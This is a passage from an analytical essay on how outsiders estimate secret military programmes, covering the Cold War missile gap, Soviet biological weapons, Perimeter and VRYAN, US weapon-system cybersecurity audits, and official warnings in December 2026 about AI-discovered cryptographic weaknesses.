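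In February 1960 the agencies approved *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their joint judgement for senior officials. The Air Force dissented because it expected even more missiles in later years. Parkinson and Potter compare both forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
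|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies had observed many tests of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was large, awkward to handle and unable to hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

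Some of the evidence already pointed to a small force. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the evidence existed but had not been found. U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union.

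The disagreement was about how often a large programme would escape notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst first considers a large programme and a small one equally likely, and thinks a small one would escape notice 90% of the time. If a large one would escape only 20% of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower the analyst's probability of a large programme from 50% to 18%. If a large one would escape 80% of the time, the probability should fall only to 47%. Proctor and Inlow reasoned as in the first case, and the Air Force as in the second.

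Secrecy within the American government made the dispute harder to settle. The Air Force had a list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared with the committee responsible for missile intelligence. When a working group finally examined about 95 possible sites, it could confirm only one, the known test range at Tyuratam. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several of the suspected sites, which ended the flights. The next estimate, in August 1960, contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ran from 200 to 700 missiles, and even the lowest was more than double the true figure.

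Analysts then gained evidence from three new sources. A satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and better ones from June 1961 showed launch sites for a newer missile. An explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960 eventually led analysts to realise that the newer missile existed. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. In early September, the agencies' estimates of Soviet strength in mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

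The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. That was probably still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the true figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. The agencies had taken almost four years to correct their error. Somebody leaked the new estimate, and Alsop published the gist of it on 25 September.

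The same estimate put the number of launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, at 250 to 300. The agencies had given essentially the same figure in June, before most of the new photographs. So they had judged one class of Soviet missile fairly well and another badly, although the Soviet government was hiding both.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Western governments made the opposite mistake with biological weapons. Smithson (2025) writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that in 1969 the CIA believed the Soviet military was sceptical of such weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme that year. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological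 weapons and came into force in 1975. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Western governments then cut budgets and closed intelligence desks, and that in 1979 a senior British official still called the threat nebulous.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and, by Smithson's count, about 65,000 staff. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise but did little civilian work. At least seven reserve plants could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

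One large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that outside experts argued for years about whether the outbreak was natural, and that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the accident only after thirteen years. American intelligence was more suspicious. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, concluded that the Soviet Union had developed and produced biological agents, though the scale of the programme remained unclear.

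Researchers disagree about why the agencies did not see more. Davis blames what he calls nuclear blindness, the belief that "it is only the size of the bang that matters". Zabrocka (2013), in *Under the Microscope*, studied declassified American intelligence documents and found that the main cause was the ambiguity of the research, since scientists use similar methods to make vaccines and weapons. She also found complacency and a lack of priority, so her explanation overlaps with Davis's. Smithson adds that biological weapons plants have few distinctive external features, which limits the usefulness of satellites.

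The correction came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990, according to Soviet documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Western experts visited some of the facilities in January 1991, and a second senior official, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. The Western governments at first kept quiet about what they had learned, so outsiders learned of it later. Pasechnik gave his first interview, to The Spectator (1993) and the BBC, more than three years after he defected.

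Defectors' accounts can also lead to overestimates. Davis writes that ICBMs with plague warheads were available before 1985, and Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek, describes plans to deliver smallpox and plague with the SS-18 missile. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead. He says its actual delivery systems, bombs and spray tanks for aircraft, could not have reached the continental United States except for Alaska. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, Alibek did not mention an SS-18 weapon in his debriefings, and American intelligence did not believe it existed. The question matters for strategic stability because only a missile would have made the programme a direct threat to American cities. The published accounts still conflict more than thirty years after the defections.

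Few people in the Soviet Union could have confirmed whether its biological research was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to the University of Maryland presentation. Hoffman's documents show that officials also misled President Mikhail Gorbachev.

The Soviets were also wrong about the United States. According to Davis, they did not believe that the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their biological weapons. American deception may have encouraged this belief. From 1969 to 1971 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological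 Weapons Program*, a summary of the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, is less definite and says that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief.

### Perimeter

Perimeter was a system for launching Soviet nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leaders who would normally give the order. Bruce Blair, an American researcher, made it public in October 1993 in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed important details.

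According to Blair, the general staff activates the system in a crisis by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles. Equipment at the station then checks for a break in communications with the general staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detects both, it assembles a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles below then fire without any action by their crews.

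American intelligence had tracked a full test nine years earlier, on 13 November 1984, when the Soviet Union launched two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. The first was one of the special rockets, and it sent the second its launch command. The Americans did not learn of this connection, and the test seemed unremarkable.

It is unclear how much the agencies found out afterwards. A secret American review of February 1990, discussed below, said that if Soviet leaders failed to authorise a launch, their arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". This could have been accurate for 1983, the main year under review, because Perimeter entered service only in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. But the review described some of Soviet command in the present tense, and censors removed parts of the text, so it does not establish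 what the agencies knew in 1990.

Accounts still differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station and that everything else was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system, described a similar sequence that used sensors for seismic shocks, radiation and air pressure, and included an attempt to reach the leadership before retaliation. But ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which reported his account, said the system was not totally automatic.

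The two accounts disagree less than the nickname "doomsday machine" suggests. In both, a person must decide to switch the system on, and Blair's account also includes people at the radio station. If a launch depended on that team's procedures, the team could have prevented a nuclear war by doing nothing, and calling the procedures mechanical describes only what the team was supposed to do. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the team was free to refuse, because the published evidence comes largely from a few former insiders, and Yarynich worried that speaking openly had put him at risk.

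It is also unclear whether ignorance of Perimeter led outsiders to overestimate or underestimate the risk of war. Blair thought that the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. In a magazine interview quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich said that Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Perimeter may therefore have made a hasty launch less likely and an accidental one more likely, and an analyst who had never heard of it would have missed both effects. Its secrecy fits the calming purpose, which did not require the Americans to know about the system, whereas deterring an American attack on the Soviet leadership would have.

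### VRYAN and the 1983 war scare

The KGB's model, VRYAN, took its name from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The most detailed official description of it is in the review mentioned above, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews.

The KGB began running the model in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70 to allow a margin. They considered 40 a critical threshold. By 1984 the rating had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee,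 reportedly received results every month.

VRYAN was an estimate of a rival's intentions from partial evidence, and its basic flaw was the designers' assumption that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. The model therefore treated American strength as danger, and better data on American factories or missiles could not have shown that Washington had no plan to attack. The board thought the approach probably appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The leaders' concern about vulnerability had some basis. In American simulations, Soviet forces that had absorbed a surprise attack could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required.

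From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. During 1983 Western visitors to the Soviet Union reported that many people there thought nuclear war was dangerously close. In November of that year NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union placed air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

The CIA wrote in a December 1983 analysis that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", as quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government documents. Two interagency estimates in 1984 stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. But the board concluded in 1990 that important Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union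 on a hair trigger". Its review remained secret until October 2015, when the National Security Archive (2015) published it after a twelve-year effort and said it showed the scare had been real.

The board mainly criticised the analysts' method. It wanted them to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in 1984 saw only a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was real, but thought that ignoring a real fear would add one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. Ignoring it would then add 0.2 points on average, or one chance in 500. That might well justify the small drawbacks of making an exercise look less threatening, even though the analyst thinks the fear is probably propaganda.

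Some historians think later accounts have exaggerated the danger. Simon Miles, who used Warsaw Pact archives, has argued that Soviet-bloc intelligence recognised Able Archer as a routine exercise and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack under its cover. Parts of the board's review support this caution. The board described its interpretation as plausible and its evidence as incomplete. It found no link between VRYAN and military plans, and could not determine how much the model influenced the Politburo. Many senior KGB specialists had serious reservations about the views of their chief, Yuri Andropov. The evidence that Soviet leaders feared growing American power over several years is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they came close to striking in November 1983.

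### Errors in both directions

| Case | Error in American estimates | What corrected it | Time until governments knew | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Far too high | Satellites and a spy | Almost 4 years | Days more, through a leak |
| Biological weapons | Far too low | A defector | About 18 years | About 20 years |
| Perimeter | Unclear | Interviews with insiders | Unknown | 9 years from the 1984 test |
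| War scare | Soviet fear probably understated, though disputed | A defector and a review | About 6 years | About 31 years, for the review |

Multiplying or dividing every estimate by a fixed allowance for secrecy would improve some estimates and make others worse. An analyst who discounted alarming reports because of the missile gap would have been even more wrong about biological weapons, and one who assumed the worst because of the biological programme would have agreed with the Air Force's inflated missile estimates in 1960.

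The two errors fit the incentives of the Soviet leadership. Khrushchev had few missiles and gained from seeming to have many, whereas his successors had reason to hide a large biological arsenal that a treaty forbade. An analyst can ask whether a government has reason to exaggerate or hide a current programme, but the answer is often unclear because the government may want to exaggerate one part and hide another. Institutional interests can also distort an estimate. The Air Force's forecasts supported its public campaign against the Eisenhower administration's defence policy, while most of the experts on biological weapons had moved to other work.

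The wider record also shows no consistent pattern. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs for use against the United States, but *Watching the Bear*, a later CIA study of its estimates, says that there was no stockpile of ready weapons. A study based on interviews with former Soviet officers found that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness, according to the History News Network. However, the CIA's 1969 judgement on biological weapons underestimated both Soviet intentions and Soviet capabilities.

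### How far the cases carry over to software

Satellites corrected the missile estimate because they could show that launch sites were absent. An analyst can learn much less about software from the same search. If an analyst puts the chance that a large cyber programme exists at 50%, and a search would miss such a programme 95% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 49%. The Air Force argued in 1960 that the search was missing the evidence, and in such a case that argument would be reasonable.

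The biological programme is a closer parallel, because its civilian and military work looked alike from outside and correcting the estimates depended on people who had taken part. But it had thousands of workers and large equipment that inspectors could recognise once inside, such as the ten fermenters at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, each four storeys high. A data centre is also large and visible, but an observer cannot tell from the building whether its computers are being used to run a commercial chatbot or plan an intrusion.

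Perimeter is perhaps the best guide to military AI. In 1984 the Americans observed the hardware at work but missed what was new, which was how the launch order reached the second missile. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program ordered the launch, so an observer could watch every test of an automated system and still not know how much authority the software has. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how countries are integrating AI into their militaries is "obviously a well-kept secret". He was explaining why it is hard to be sure that the United States and China will both keep human control over nuclear weapons.

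The American board learned the size of VRYAN's database, its scale and its threshold, but it could not tell how much Soviet leaders relied on the results, which was the most important fact. An analyst with a complete copy of a rival's AI warning system would face the same problem.

Late corrections are also a bigger problem for software. A launcher that satellites found in 1961 would still be there the next year, so a correction that took four years was useful. An AI model or an intrusion tool may be obsolete long before such a late correction arrives.

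### Secrets that have not come out

All four cases concern a state that collapsed. Its former officials could talk to foreigners, and some of its documents left the country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more about the biological programme from interviews than from declassified records. The sample has a strong selection bias, because governments that remain in power and control their former employees are less likely to supply such cases. Even Russia opened up only partly. Leitenberg testified in 2014 that the three main military biological laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and that it was impossible to know whether offensive work continued there.

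How secrets come out also affects which errors historians find. A false suspicion can last much longer than a real secret because an imaginary programme has no staff who might defect. For example, Soviet intelligence never found the secret American biological programme that double agents had described, but KGB officers went on telling Soviet scientists that the Americans were doing the same work. Where evidence comes mainly from defectors and leaks, historians are therefore likely to discover more underestimates than overestimates, even if analysts made both equally often. The missile gap is an exception because photographs could show that the missiles were not there.

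Researchers also pay more attention to dramatic failures than to ordinary successes. The agencies' fairly accurate count of medium-range missiles in 1961 is much less famous than their error about ICBMs. The four cases therefore cannot show how often estimates of secret programmes are wrong, but they show that an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 35 or more and that an error can go uncorrected for nearly two decades.

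## Official disclosures: audits, inventories and public warnings

Declassified archives mostly describe programmes that ended decades ago. To study current ones, outside analysts rely partly on what governments choose to publish, such as audits, test reports, lists of AI projects and public warnings. The officials who write these documents usually know more than they are allowed to publish, so analysts also have to consider what they left out.

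### The 2018 audit of American weapon systems

The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is an unusually detailed public account of how easily an intruder could break into American weapon systems. The auditors interviewed officials at nine programme offices and read reports of tests that the Defense Department ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development. In such tests, friendly hackers attack a system so that its engineers can fix the flaws before it enters service. Nearly every major programme tested had flaws serious enough to threaten its mission.

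One two-person test team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control in a day. Another made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them when installing the software.

A Pentagon test official objected that these times mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months or years on a break-in. The findings on detection are more worrying. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went undetected despite being deliberately noisy. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. Another system had an alarm that identified the intruders, but it was always red, and the operators had learned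 to ignore it. Gartzke and Lindsay considered undetected intrusions the most dangerous kind in a nuclear crisis.

Programmes did not always fix the flaws they knew about. One had corrected only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and its officials blamed a contractor's error. Some delays had better reasons. Another programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, and a bad patch on a missile could be catastrophic.

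The audit probably understates how many flaws the tested weapons had at the time, but it is poor evidence of how many remain today. Most tests lasted only days or weeks, and one team had 41 hours. The testers mostly used basic or moderately advanced methods and generally did not test industrial control systems. In one case they could not attack the contractor's own network, although the weapon relied on it. Programme officials complained that testers received design information that an enemy would have had to discover. The testers replied that an enemy has more time and money, so the extra information makes the test more realistic. The audit may still overstate the weakness of weapons in service, because engineers may have fixed some flaws before delivery.

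The GAO left out the specific vulnerabilities and the names of the programmes and test reports so that it could publish the audit. It illustrated its points with a fictitious weapon and said it was "deliberately vague" in some examples. The Defense Department checked the text before release, and Congress was to receive a classified briefing. The audit's definition of a weapon system covers aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the two-person team took over a radio or a missile-warning satellite, which is the most important detail for estimating the risk to nuclear command and control.

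### Later audits and the cuts to the testing office

The GAO has returned to the subject several times. In 2021 it found that three of the five weapons contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. In 2022 it published a review of cybersecurity at the agency that maintains American warheads. The Pentagon's own fail-safe review, which looked for ways nuclear weapons might be used by mistake or without authority, is classified.

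GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concerns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, including those for cyber weaknesses. The office publishes an annual report. Since the fiscal year 2021 edition, it has also prepared a restricted version with controlled unclassified information that the public version omits, and it keeps some results in classified annexes. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require.

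| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. But staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified work. Cyber staffing had almost recovered by January 2026, so the damage to cyber testing may be smaller than the total suggests, although lost experience takes longer to replace than staff numbers.

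The cuts also make the office's future reports harder to interpret. In the missile-gap dispute, a search that found nothing was good evidence against a large programme only if it would probably have found one. Likewise, if the office reports fewer flaws in 2027 than in 2024, the reason may be that weapons have become safer or that fewer people are looking for flaws.

### Counting military AI

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI, a requirement that began with an executive order in December 2020. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The published lists therefore do not show how the government uses AI for tasks such as analysing satellite images of missile bases.

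The Defense Department compiles its own inventory of AI projects. GAO reviews published in 2022 reported that it listed at least 685 projects as of 2021, including several that supported major weapon systems, and excluded classified projects. Even a complete count would be a weak measure of risk, because a program that predicts when lorry engines will fail counts as much as one that recommends targets. Officials are also most likely to classify the projects that bear on nuclear forces, so an analyst cannot extrapolate from the unclassified ones.

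### What Britain, China and Russia publish

Britain publishes useful figures about attacks on itself. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave support in 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. It classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, and 18 as highly significant. These counts include only detected attacks and do not cover Britain's own offensive tools. In 2023 the National Cyber Force, which carries out British offensive cyber operations, published the principles it follows but not the details of its operations.

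China publishes defence white papers and a total for its military budget, and its cyber agencies issue technical reports accusing the United States of hacking. Russia publishes its policy on the use of nuclear weapons, last revised in November 2024, but classifies much of its military spending. Neither country publishes anything comparable to the GAO's audit, so most official evidence of badly protected weapons comes from the United States. An analyst who only counted published flaws would conclude that the United States, the most open of the three countries, had the worst defences.

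### The encryption warning of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, American agencies warned the public about a recent secret discovery concerning public-key cryptography, the mathematics that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check that the other is genuine. Armed forces need both functions, since an enemy who broke the mathematics might read or forge orders. The two widely used families of methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem.

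A large enough quantum computer could break both, but nobody has built one yet. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore published post-quantum cryptography standards to replace them. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The public first heard about a different discovery, about lattices. Anthropic, an American AI company, had found it with unreleased models and shown it privately to several cryptographers in November. By 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic bombshells, according to a timeline in the newsletter thezvi. On 29 November a man who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of the title of Anthropic's main paper, and by the next morning someone had unscrambled it.

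Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November. The main one describes a way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. A panel of more than 20 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released an assessment the same day. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. Anthropic said that the result nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice the standards use. The proofs were public, so anyone with the training could read them and disagree.

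The warning about the undisclosed discovery came two days later, on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in current use, and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat".

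On the same day, the NSA (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the office of the White House's national cyber director wrote in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography now in use. Neither text named the algorithm. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about something other than Anthropic's published work (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

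ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* described the agencies as unable to agree. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the agencies were "answering different questions". That seems right, because the joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if a few governments could already attack a few valuable targets, or if everyone would be at risk in five years.

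The NSA was also concerned about messages that adversaries are recording now to decrypt later. For some networks, this makes the threat serious today, even though nobody can yet decrypt the messages. Suppose a network needs four years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for 20. An adversary that learns to break the old encryption in year ten can read everything it recorded during those first four years while the contents are still sensitive.

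Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's advice that evening. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that he brought his company's deadline for the change forward from 2029 to 2027. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA. He gave no specifics and considered Britain's timetable sufficient. It runs to 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

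Outsiders looked for clues to the algorithm. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, a compilation of other outlets' reports, cites an NBC News story based on one unnamed source. The source said the research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two common elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but did not affect RSA. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the small print of the NSA's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. But when someone asked Prince what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", as quoted in Gongora's *Digital security*. His answer does not disprove the NBC report, because a person who has promised to keep a secret might deliberately name too broad a category.

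Experts have read the NSA's advice this way before. In 2015 the agency told partners that had not yet adopted its recommended elliptic-curve algorithms not to spend much on doing so. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) found the passage "puzzling and unexpected". Like Valsorda, they had to work out the agency's reasons from its wording alone.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They still did not name the algorithm or describe the resources an attack would require.

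The amount of computation required matters at least as much as the name. The best published attack on a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which no existing computer could complete. If the new method needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call it a serious weakness but nobody could use it. If it needs 2⁶⁰, a well-funded intelligence agency could probably read selected traffic now. Every public statement up to 5 December is consistent with 2¹⁰⁰, and most could be consistent with 2⁶⁰ if each attack still took enough effort to limit its use to a few targets. Within hours of the lattice result, by contrast, outsiders had a published method and an estimate of the computation it required.

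### What a vague reassurance is worth

An outsider can work out how far a statement like the agencies' should change an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks it equally likely that important systems are safe or unsafe. Officials would issue the reassurance 90% of the time if the systems are safe. They would also issue it 60% of the time if they are not, perhaps to prevent a panic or to avoid telling an enemy where to look. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the systems are safe, given the statement, is

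(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The reassurance raises the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 60%. Its value as evidence depends almost entirely on what officials would have said if the news were bad.

| Chance of the same statement if systems are unsafe | Probability of safety after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |

Silence would have been more informative than a reassurance. With the original numbers, officials say nothing 10% of the time when systems are safe and 40% of the time when they are not, so silence would lower the probability of safety to 20%. Officials therefore have a reason to issue reassurances routinely, which makes each one less informative.

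A repeated statement adds little unless the agencies making it have separate evidence. If a second agency examined the problem independently and issued the same statement, the analyst's figure would rise from 60% to 69%. But the three American agencies signed a single text, and a British government spokeswoman said that the NCSC agreed with the American assertion. Britain may have checked the discovery itself, since Whitehouse called it valid, but outsiders do not know what evidence he saw.

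Expensive actions are usually better evidence than statements because, as Fearon argued about bargaining, a claim that costs nothing is easy to make whether or not it is true. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256. Suppose a company would do something this expensive 60% of the time if it knew of a serious weakness and 15% of the time otherwise. An analyst who started from even odds should then put the chance of a serious weakness at 80%. Cloudflare's decision deserves less weight because the company sells internet security and its shares rose 13.3% after the warning.

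### The case for withholding the details

There is a strong argument for keeping the method secret. A software company can often fix a zero-day within days or weeks, but encryption is built into cash machines, power grids and industrial equipment. Some of this equipment is decades old, and owners will have to physically replace many devices. If the companies had published a working attack, anyone could have used it long before all these owners could defend against it. Even naming the algorithm would have shown rival researchers that an attack existed and where to look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. They gave no reason, but a date could help a rival estimate how capable a model it would need to make the same discovery.

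It is unclear how much time secrecy gives defenders. After the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to suspend such testing, they argued that it should continue, writing that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". If they are right, another country may find the flaw while defenders are still replacing their equipment. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, told CBS News (*NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*) that AI companies need to protect their models like national security assets. Someone who stole such a model might not need the unpublished paper to find the flaw.

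Secrecy also harms defenders. An organisation that uses both RSA and elliptic curves could not tell from the official texts which to replace first. Valsorda thought RSA and larger curves could serve as a stopgap, but anyone who took Prince literally would have rejected RSA. Investors had no better information, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by more than 10% to its lowest level in two years.

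The earlier lattice episode had already divided observers. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it "shameful" that people had kept a harmless result secret for weeks, causing unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the commentators and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, but concedes that news of the expert panel's existence fed the rumours it was meant to calm. Many people wrongly inferred from the harmless lattice papers that nothing else was going on, as thezvi points out.

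Researchers can sometimes prove a result without revealing the method. ShiftArray's *Quantum Computing May Be Closer to Breaking Modern Cryptography Than Previously Thought* reports that a team from Google and other institutions withheld its design from a 2026 paper on quantum attacks against 256-bit elliptic curves. The team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the design exists and works as described. Outsiders could have learned from a similar proof how many steps the new attack takes. Adversaries would have learned this too, and might have worked harder once they knew the attack was within reach.

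The companies publish a biased sample of their findings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, nor did the lattice result in November. The companies withheld the findings that did affect such systems. It would be responsible for them to continue doing so, but analysts who judge AI's code-breaking ability from published papers would then consistently underestimate the practical danger.

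Foreign governments have the same gap in their knowledge and more reason to worry about it, because the NSA also spies on them and the US government now knows of weaknesses in cryptography that much of the world uses. American rules on whether to keep or disclose zero-days were written for flaws that a vendor can patch. China's national standard for digital signatures, SM2, uses its own 256-bit elliptic curve. SM2 may also be weak if the new method works on such curves in general, but it may be safe if the method depends on features of particular curves. Chinese officials could not tell from the American statements which is the case. In a crisis, they might have to decide without that information whether their military messages were still secret and their orders still genuine.

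## Leaks and incident records: estimating secret cyber capabilities

Governments decide what goes into their audits and public warnings. Outside analysts also have evidence that no government chose to release, such as documents that insiders leak or hackers steal, and records of attacks that victims or security companies noticed. This evidence covers only part of what exists, so to estimate the total, analysts must estimate what share it covers.

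### What leaks have added

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the Washington Post a classified American intelligence budget. The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), a reprint of the Post's story, says that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A $652 million project called GENIE broke into foreign networks and left hidden programs, called implants, that let American operators take control. NDTV's *US conducted 231 'offensive cyber operations' in 2011* (2013) says that most of the operations targeted Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, and that officials expected GENIE to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013.

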